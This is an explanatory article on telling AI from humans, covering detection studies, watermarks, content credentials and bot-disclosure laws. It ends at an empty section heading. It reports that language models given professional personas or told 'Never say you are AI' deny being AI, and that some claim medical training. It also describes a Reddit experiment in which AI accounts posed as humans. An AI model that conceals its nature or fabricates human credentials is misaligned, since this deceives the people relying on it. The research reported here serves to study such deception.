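# Can people tell whether they are dealing with an AI or a human? Watermarks, content credentials, personhood credentials and disclosure laws

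## Why can't people simply tell, and what would a trustworthy signal need?

AI identification means establishing whether a text, image, video, call or online account comes from an AI system or a human being. It became a practical problem once large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and image and video generators began to produce material that ordinary people take for human work. Several remedies now exist, all intended to help people who cannot check for themselves. Some laws require bots to identify themselves as bots. AI companies hide watermarks, which are patterns that the right software can detect, in the words, pixels or sound that their systems produce. Camera makers and software firms attach signed records of where a file came from, and other organisations issue credentials showing that an account belongs to a real person.

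Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia send "wrong number" text messages in bulk. Each message seems meant for someone else, and the sender apologises and starts to chat. This begins a romance-baiting scam, in which weeks of friendly or romantic talk lead up to a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of these operations, many of them trafficking victims whom the syndicates forced to write the messages. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, typically to translate, polish or draft replies.

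The recipient of such a message may want to know whether they are dealing with an AI, whether a human is involved, and whether that human is who they claim to be. In this case, a model may have drafted the words, but a coerced worker is at the keyboard, and the woman from the beauty industry whom the worker claims to be does not exist. Answering one question does not settle the others. A watermark in the drafted text would help answer only the first, and a credential showing that the sender was a real person would have been accurate but would not have helped the victim.

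### How well people judge unaided

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether people notice an AI when they have no reason to expect one. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to comply, and the human partners got 18%. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of those decided that they were dealing with a person after all. The gap in compliance is weak evidence because the sample was tiny, the human partners had six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. These limitations do less to explain why the volunteers failed to notice the AI. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias,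 but it would also fit the idea that people can find the cues once they are told to look.

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator chats by text with a human and a machine at the same time, knows that one of them is a machine, and has to pick the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play a particular character. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the same instructions. Without a character, the two models won only 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the interrogators were not just guessing. In a repeat with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59% and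 Llama 56%.

Judges who were wrong 73% of the time must have been picking up some difference between the model and the humans and misreading it, so the two were not indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a human, and that the model matched that idea better than many humans did. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made interrogators reliably more accurate. They relied on small talk in 61% of games. Those who typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions did best, but few people would do either when talking to a stranger. The model needed a character prompt, but anyone who wants a chatbot to pass as human can write one.

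Most people are also poor at judging a finished text when they can't question its author. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) sums up older experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions correctly 50 to 52% of the time, no better than chance, and readers of poems scored 46.6%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a 2025 test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. People who often use ChatGPT for writing are an exception. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that a majority vote of five such people misjudged just one of 300 articles. So article-length prose from the models of that time contained usable cues, and practice taught people to see them. Someone who receives a two-line text has far less to read and no panel to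 consult.

People's accuracy at identifying AI-generated still images varies too much between studies for a single figure to describe it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults judged 85% of portraits correctly, though accuracy fell from 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used deliberately difficult pictures, and 165 people judged 54% correctly. Newer generators' images are not always harder to identify. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people faces from five generators. Before any training, their accuracy on single images ranged from about 57% for StyleGAN2, from 2020, to 89% for the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

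Training helped in most conditions of that experiment, and the benefit lasted for at least five months. It worked best when it covered the generator that the viewer was about to face, but in ordinary life nobody knows which generator that will be. Guo and colleagues found that after general training, people wrongly rejected more real photographs in three of the five groups.

People often misjudge whether a video is real or AI-generated. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The viewers classified 62.5% correctly. In a smaller test with 87 viewers, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found an accuracy of 60% overall but only 43% on clips generated from a written description alone. The same viewers mistook more than a third of the real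 clips for AI. For crisis footage, where mistakes matter more, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a recognition rate of 60.3% for generated clips and 52.9% for those from commercial closed systems.

An accuracy of 62.5% is less useful than it sounds when most videos are real. Suppose that one in ten videos in a viewer's feed is AI-generated, and that the viewer is right 62.5% of the time about both kinds. Out of 100 videos, the viewer will correctly suspect about 6 of the 10 AI clips and wrongly suspect about 34 of the 90 real ones, so about five out of six suspicions will be false. Feeling certain doesn't help much either. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their own scores accurately on average, but those who were overconfident about individual clips were also more inclined to call clips human-made and to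 want to share them.

### Software that judges style

Machines now beat people at some of these tasks. On the portraits that Kim and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI image but also labeled 23% of the real photographs as AI. Both are general-purpose models. The usual tool for text is a dedicated style classifier, a program trained on samples of human and AI writing. It scores how closely a new text resembles the AI samples and labels the text as AI-written if the score passes a threshold.

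A mark is a machine-readable signal, either a watermark or signed metadata, that somebody attached on purpose to show that content came from an AI system. A detector can check whether the mark is there. A classifier works without a mark, so it can be used on text from any source, but its only evidence is how closely the text resembles AI writing, and that changes with every new model and every unusual writer.

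The most detailed independent figures come from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, then ran the originals and the rewrites through Pangram, a commercial classifier. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts as AI, a false positive rate (the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly reports as AI) of 0.02%. But it classified 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose files anyone can download.

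Detectors face a trade-off between missing AI text and wrongly flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each of the 23 models and flagged any abstract that set off at least one. This caught nearly every AI rewrite but also wrongly flagged one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 models together wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

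Pangram withdrew the tested version at the end of September 2026. Its successor flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats as free of AI text, and caught 71% of the AI texts in languages other than English. In a small check on unedited text for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no errors. Error rates also depend on which verdicts the user counts as positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both tools rarely gave a plain "AI" verdict to admissions essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts and lower confidence levels also counted.

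An "AI" verdict from a good classifier is therefore fairly strong evidence on the kinds of text researchers have tested, while a "human" verdict is weak evidence. The record of older tools gives reason for caution even about "AI" verdicts. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays written by non-native speakers and produced false positives. It also distinguishes three tasks that users often confuse: classifying a text as machine-like, attributing it to the process that produced it, and certifying that a given person wrote it under given conditions. Institutions already act on detector scores. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of that track, without review.

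### Who has to do their part

A deliberate signal avoids guesswork about style, but people who cannot examine it themselves have to rely on a chain of other parties. First, someone has to make the signal, such as an AI company that watermarks its videos or an issuer that checks people and grants them credentials. Then someone has to carry it, usually a platform or messaging app, which may compress the file or discard the data attached to it. Finally, someone has to run the detector and turn the result into a label that people can see or hear. Viewers see only the label or its absence, so they cannot tell which party failed. If nine in ten generators marked their output, nine in ten platforms preserved the mark and nine in ten apps displayed it, and these rates were independent, only about 73% of AI videos would reach viewers with a label.

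Such signals fail in three ways. Removal destroys or detaches a mark, either deliberately or through ordinary copying and compression, so that AI content passes as unmarked. Forgery puts a valid-looking mark or credential on content or an account that should not have it. An impostor can forge a proof of humanity, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can forge an AI mark on it. Finally, the signal may never have existed, because the maker of the content used a tool that does not apply one. Better engineering can make removal and forgery harder, but it cannot add signals to content from tools whose operators don't take part. Such tools will remain available because anyone can download, run and alter open-weight models.

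For this reason, a missing mark doesn't prove that a person made a picture. Suppose that half of the pictures in a feed come from AI and that 60% of those carry a readable mark. Of every 100 pictures, 70 have no mark, and 20 of those, nearly three in ten, are AI-generated. This example overstates how useful a missing mark is, because it assumes that unmarked AI pictures turn up at random. People who intend to deceive will choose tools that don't add marks, so a missing mark is least useful for judging the content most likely to do harm.

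### Marking the AI or certifying the human

Marking AI output depends on the cooperation of both the companies that build the systems and the people who use them, so a determined deceiver can opt out. Marking can still be quite useful, because most users do not want to deceive anyone, and many who do will not look beyond the most convenient product.

Another approach is to certify humans instead of marking AI output. If real people carried a credential that a machine could not obtain, a website could turn away any account without one, even if the bot's makers did not cooperate. Honest people would then have to enrol with an issuer, keep the credential safe and present it, and anyone who lacked the right documents or declined to take part would start to look like a bot. A missing credential is as ambiguous as a missing mark as long as many real people have none. Personhood credentials aim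 to reduce the loss of privacy by showing that the holder is a real person without revealing who.

Certification also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because a credential shows only that some human is behind an account, not what wrote a message or whether the sender is who they say they are. A certified human can still paste in a chatbot's words. The scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied often set up profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100, so a trade in borrowed identities already exists.

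### Hashes, digital signatures and certificates

Signed records of a file's origin and many digital credentials use the same cryptographic tools. For example, a school might send parents the notice "Pick-up on Friday is at 3 pm."

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common standard, the word "hello" produces a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. Comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed but not who sent it, since a forger can alter the file and calculate a new hash.

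A digital signature closes that gap. The school holds two matching keys, a secret one for signing and a public one that lets anybody check the result. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, suppose the hash of the notice is 4, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign, the school raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A parent's phone raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash of the notice, so the signature is valid. If someone changes 3 pm to 5 pm, the hash becomes a different number, say 9, and the check fails. A forger would need the secret key, which is easy to work out for anyone who can split 33 into 3 times 11. Real keys commonly use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way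 to split those.

The phone still has to check that this public key belongs to the school and not to an impostor. It does this with a certificate, a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular name. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims, signs the certificate with its own key. Phones and browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. The user therefore relies on the authority, and on the company that compiled the list, rather than on the school to establish whose key it is. A fraudster who registers a name that looks like the school's can obtain a valid certificate for that name, and a thief who steals the school's secret key can sign as the school until someone notices and revokes the certificate.

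A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these words, but not that the words are true or that a human wrote them. If the school secretary has a chatbot write the notice and then signs it, the parents' phones will still verify the signature.

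## Must a bot say that it is a bot, and does it?

The simplest remedy is for the bot to identify itself, and proposals to require this by law are older than ChatGPT. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) suggested a law that would make designers build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and make each system identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, under which a person with a red flag had to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh conceded that the Act restricted cars more than safety required, partly to the benefit of the railways, and Parliament dropped the flag three decades later. But he thought that the public deserves a warning while a technology is new, and that society might repeal a red flag law for AI too once it had adjusted.

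The proposal went further than most later statutes. It covered self-driving cars and online poker bots, and it required disclosure to other machines, so that a car buyer's bot could detect whether it was haggling with the dealer or the dealer's bot. Walsh accepted that the rule would harm some uses, such as interactive fiction, which may be more engaging if the machine can pass for human. Apple's Siri was already close to breaking the rule in 2015, when it answered Walsh's question about whether it was an AI by saying that the question was rather personal.

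The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted harsher laws. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for real people "counterfeit people" and argued for banning both making them and passing them off as real. If the comparison with forged banknotes holds, the harm extends beyond the people who are fooled, because everyone else starts to doubt genuine people. Legislators have mostly followed Walsh, letting companies build humanlike bots but requiring a notice, under conditions that vary widely from place to place.

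### One sales chat under four laws

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 UK adults for *RealityTest* (2026), and 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were talking to a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. Suppose an online shop runs its sales chat on a language model. The chat window shows a photograph of a woman called Emma, and nothing on the page mentions AI. The chatbot recommends a mattress and describes it accurately.

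In California the shop is probably within the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, took effect in July 2019 and was the first state law of its kind. Its operative text, now in *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes a hidden bot illegal only when three conditions hold. Whoever uses the bot must intend to mislead the other person about its artificial identity, must do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and must be seeking a sale or a vote. Emma's name and photograph are good evidence of the first condition. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the shop meant to deceive customers about the content of the chat, and Emma's description of the mattress was true. One could argue that the content includes Emma's implied claim to be a person, but then the second condition would add very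 little to the first.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose it only if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. An indirect question, such as "Do you ever sleep?", probably doesn't qualify.

Utah's rule is stricter for people in licensed occupations, who must disclose the AI before a high-risk interaction begins. An interaction is high-risk, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or gives advice that people may rely on for significant decisions. The original statute required disclosure at the start of every consumer interaction in these occupations, as Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains, but the legislature narrowed it in 2025. The mattress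 shop isn't covered by this stricter rule, but it might still choose to disclose early because the Utah Legislature's *Safe harbor* (2026) shields a company from enforcement if its AI clearly identifies itself from the outset.

Emma would most likely be illegal in Maine. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that they are engaging with a human, unless the consumer is notified. A human name and face are enough to mislead a reasonable consumer, and the law applies regardless of the shop's intentions or the accuracy of the sales talk.

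In the European Union, by contrast, disclosure is the default. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires that people interacting directly with an AI system be told so no later than the first interaction, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not bind the courts, but they are the best indication of how regulators will read the article. They limit the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt" that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a human's does not, so Emma needs a notice.

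The Commission also lists notices that are not enough on their own, including a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", and a general statement that the website uses AI. One prominent notice before the first message would usually be enough. Emma would also have to say that it is a bot if a customer asked or seemed confused about this.

Article 50(1) places this duty on the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, not on the deployer, the company that uses it. A shop that had Emma built and runs it under its own name is a provider. If the shop subscribes to another company's chatbot, the supplier must build in the notice. AI agents that book or buy things for someone must disclose that they are AI and whom they act for.

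Article 50(1) would not apply if a real employee called Emma used AI to draft replies, then checked and sent them herself. The Commission warns companies not to claim this exemption just because a human could have stepped in. But the exemption may cover romance-baiting scams in which coerced workers paste in a chatbot's words. Fraud laws also cover those scams, but the syndicates ignore them.

### Companion chatbots and Colorado's reversal

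Companion chatbots offer friendship or romance, and most of their users know at the start that they are talking to software. The worry is that they lose sight of this. Since November 2025, New York has therefore required these chatbots to give a notice at the start and at least every three hours of continued conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled, much as Maine's law does. It also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. In 2026, Washington adopted a companion chatbot law that requires repeated notices.

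In 2024 Colorado passed a general duty to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI, as part of a wider AI Act, but dropped it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as centred on notices about automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. A guide from GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, lists the stand-alone chatbot notice among the duties the replacement removed.

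Colorado restored part of that duty within weeks, when Polis signed HB 26-1263 on 29 May. From 1 January 2027, operators of publicly available conversational AI services must tell users that the service is AI, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). They must repeat the notice and also give it in response to the user, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). A Senate committee adopted an exemption for features inside other software that its makers did not design for emotional companionship, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, and Emma would probably qualify. So in December 2026 Colorado has no chatbot notice requirement in force, and the coming one is aimed mainly at companions and general-purpose chatbots. Arnold & Porter's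 *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists Utah and Texas among the other states that have recently scaled back AI laws.

### The free-speech objection

American statutes are so narrow partly because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued against broad bot laws. They warned that enforcing a bot notice could expose anonymous speakers, even though the notice itself censors nothing and does not name the person behind the account. If the authorities accuse someone of running an unlabelled bot, that person may have to prove that they are human, which could force an anonymous critic of the government to reveal who they are. Lamo and Calo also regarded bots as a young medium for satire, art and criticism, which a compulsory notice could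 spoil.

The usual reply is that courts treat commercial speech differently. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has given states more room to require plain factual disclosures in advertising, and "this is a bot" is a plain fact. I find it hard to see how disclosure would unmask anyone in Emma's case, since the owner's name is on the website.

The objection is stronger against the election half of SB 1001, since political speech gets the strongest protection and the Court has upheld a right to hand out anonymous leaflets. It is stronger still against a universal duty like Walsh's or a ban like Dennett's. SB 1001 applies only to deliberate deception, which makes the law easier to defend in court but a violation much harder to prove.

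### What a seller gains by hiding the bot

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and colleagues, is the classic field experiment on how disclosure affects sales. A financial company had human workers or a voice chatbot make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. When the chatbot did not say it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who were told cut the calls short and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was the same.

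That figure comes from one company and one product, at a time when the public had rarely spoken to a capable machine, so it is a poor guide to 2026. Newer results are mixed. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. But when Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI, labelling them as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The penalty for disclosure seems to depend on what the audience wants from the speaker, and a seller who expects a penalty has a motive not to disclose.

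Fines could outweigh that motive even if inspectors caught few offenders. Suppose that a hidden bot sells to 5% of customers and a disclosed one to 1%, with a profit of $50 per sale. Hiding the bot then earns the shop an extra $2 per chat. If the fine were $2,500 per chat, which Alston & Bird give as Utah's maximum civil penalty per violation, hiding the bot would become unprofitable once regulators penalised more than one chat in 1,250. Deterrence therefore depends on whether anybody finds the bots.

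### Catching a hidden bot

SB 1001 has been in force for more than seven years without producing a prominent case, though regulators may have settled some matters quietly. It gives deceived customers no right to sue under it. They can try California's general unfair competition law, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. A bill to amend the statute stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a breach of its terms a violation of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

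The EU has stronger tools. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of Article 50 can complain to a national market surveillance authority, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI had no grace period for older systems. But it has applied for only four months, which is a short time to investigate and fine a company.

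Someone also has to make a complaint. Customers who take Emma for a human see nothing to report. Those who suspect a bot have only a short chat as evidence, and style classifiers are unreliable on short texts, while the proof is on the company's servers. An operator who is abroad, or who opens a new account for every conversation, is even harder to reach.

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows that undisclosed bots can operate on a forum for months. The researchers targeted r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments over roughly four months, The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction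 Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

Reddit removed some of the accounts as fakes, but neither the company nor the moderators knew that an experiment was under way. The forum's users learned of it in April 2025, after the researchers had told the moderators. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit then suspended the remaining accounts and threatened legal action, and that the university told reporters the results would not be published. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

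Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the withdrawn draft found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That figure deserves caution because it counts the awards users give to comments that changed their minds, and the draft never went through review. The researchers also didn't post comparable comments labelled as AI, so the result can't show how much concealment contributed. The damage to the forum is easier to believe. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Her concern is a small-scale version of Dennett's worry about counterfeits.

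The statutes in California, Utah and Maine would not have covered the experiment, because the accounts sold nothing and sought no votes. Article 50(1) did not yet apply. Even today, a case under it might depend on whether manual checks by the researchers meant that Reddit users were talking to them rather than to the model.

### Asking the bot

Utah's law relies on suspicious customers to ask whether they are dealing with a bot, and the Commission expects an honest answer when they do. *RealityTest* gave 784 people in 49 countries short scenarios, such as a chat with a bank or a dating match, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly whether it was an AI. Others asked whether the speaker was married, or proposed a video call. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend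 a real match. The true share may be a little higher, since some participants wrote only that they would ask, but a duty to disclose that applies only after a clear request will miss many people who are already suspicious.

The researchers then asked the direct questions of 17 text models and 6 speech models, which had been instructed to play roles such as a customer service agent. The instructions did not mention disclosure. Text models stated that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its successor GPT-5.1, so training can change this behaviour a great deal. The wording of the question affected the rate even more than the choice of model did. Answers that dodged the question counted as failures, so a low score does not mean that a model usually claimed to be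 human.

A company that deploys a model can largely stop it from disclosing that it is an AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the models that disclosed most often, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in close to 90% of cases when it was given no role, and in fewer than 5% with that sentence. Models released since then may resist such an instruction better. Developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that their models will continue to disclose.

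AI models disclose that they are AI less often when they are given a professional role, even if nobody tells them to hide it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models with questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With no role, or as a plain AI assistant, they acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers. As a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, classical musician or small business owner, they did so in 36%. The rate was lowest for the neurosurgeon, at 24%, and some models claimed to have attended medical school and done a surgical residency. Nobody asked the models outright whether they were AI, so these answers might not breach a law like Utah's that requires disclosure in response to a clear request, but they would still mislead a patient about who was giving the advice.

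Diep also found that adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. Because a single sentence can greatly raise or lower disclosure, a chatbot's written instructions may be the best evidence an investigator could get. A shop that had told Emma never to admit to being an AI would struggle to deny that it meant to mislead customers about what Emma was, though in California a prosecutor would still have to prove that it deceived them about the mattress.

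## How is a watermark hidden in AI-written text?

A text watermark comes from the way the software chooses each word, so it does not depend on what a chatbot tells people about itself.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but is unlikely to be "sugary". Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 50%, "grey" 30% and "windy" 20%. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "overcast" if the number is below 0.5, "grey" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "windy" if it is higher.

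The source of that number makes no difference to the reader. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same, but someone who knows pi and sees the list of moves afterwards can work out where they came from.

A watermark uses a secret key in place of pi. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash-like function, which returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. A detector with the same key can recalculate those numbers from the text alone, without the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. This is essential because a teacher checking an essay has neither. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, describes detection without them as the main technical problem his scheme solved.

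### Green lists

The green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), is the easiest scheme to follow. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, say half, on a green list and the rest on a red list. It then adds a bonus to the model's score for every green token before turning the scores into probabilities. The lists change with the preceding tokens, so "overcast" may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

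A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50% chance and only "overcast" was green, the bonus would raise its chance to 88%.

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), states the test in one line:

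z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 128, z is 28 divided by 7.07, or about 3.96. A count that high would occur by chance about 4 times in 100,000. If a false positive rate of 1% were acceptable, the detector could flag the text at 117 green tokens.

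A shorter green list or a larger bonus makes the watermark stronger. With a bonus of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 in as few as 35 tokens when the software compared several possible continuations before choosing one. But the bonus also changes what the model writes, which can introduce errors. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 99.9% after "2 + 2 =". If "4" is red and all the alternatives are green, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.1% to 0.7%.

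### Aaronson's method

While at OpenAI in autumn 2022, Aaronson worked out a scheme without this side effect, but he never published a paper on it. For each candidate token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then calculates r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result.

Suppose that r is 0.6 for "overcast", 0.8 for "grey" and 0.5 for "windy". With the probabilities from before, "overcast" scores 0.6 squared, or 0.36, "grey" scores 0.8 to the power of 3.33, or about 0.48, and "windy" scores 0.5 to the 5th power, or about 0.03. The software picks "grey" because it has the highest score. Less likely words have larger exponents, which lower their scores, so "windy" would have needed an r above 0.86 to be picked.

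The handicap keeps each token's chance of being chosen equal to the probability the model gave it. A token with probability p gets a result below some value x with probability x^p. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1−p, so the chance that all of them stay below x is x^(1−p). The token's own result has density p·x^(p−1) at x, and multiplying this by x^(1−p) gives p, whatever x is. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives the token's chance of winning, which is also p. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" therefore still appears half the time. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free, and *TTMark* (2026) also defines the term by averaging over the secret key.

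The detector adds up −ln(1−r) for the tokens in the text. If the text was written without the key, r is a random number, and the score averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with a high r. For example, "grey", which has an r of 0.8, scores 1.61. When the model faces an even choice between two words, the average score is 1.5. Two hundred such choices would total about 300, while 200 tokens written without the key would average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14.

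The weakness of this method is that the choice of the next token is no longer random once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) note in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that the method tends to produce identical outputs for identical prompts. A user who asks for a second version of a poem may get the first one again.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

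Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, still chooses words partly at random. The software draws several candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities, sometimes drawing the same word more than once, and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every word a 0 or a 1. The word with the higher value wins its match, and the software breaks ties at random.

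In a tournament with two rounds, the four candidates might be "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "windy". Suppose the key gives "overcast" a 0 in the first round and the other two words a 1. "Grey" beats "overcast" in the first match. The second match, between "grey" and "windy", is a tie, and "windy" wins the toss. In the second round, the key gives "grey" a 0 and "windy" a 1, so the model writes "windy".

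The detector recalculates the values of each word in the text, 1 and 1 for the word in this example, and averages them over the whole passage. Text written without the key averages about 0.5. If two words are equally likely, the winner of a single match has a 62.5% chance of having the value 1, a small excess that adds up over many words and rounds.

The tournament favours no word on average, because each of the four candidates is an ordinary draw from the model's probabilities and has the same chance of winning before anyone knows the key. Real systems use more rounds. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the scheme on an open model with nine rounds, which corresponds to 512 candidates. The software calculates the winner's probabilities directly instead of drawing every candidate. SynthID-Text also switches the watermark off when the same few preceding tokens come up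 again, because a repeated phrase would otherwise push the next word in the same direction each time.

### Predictable text has little room for a watermark

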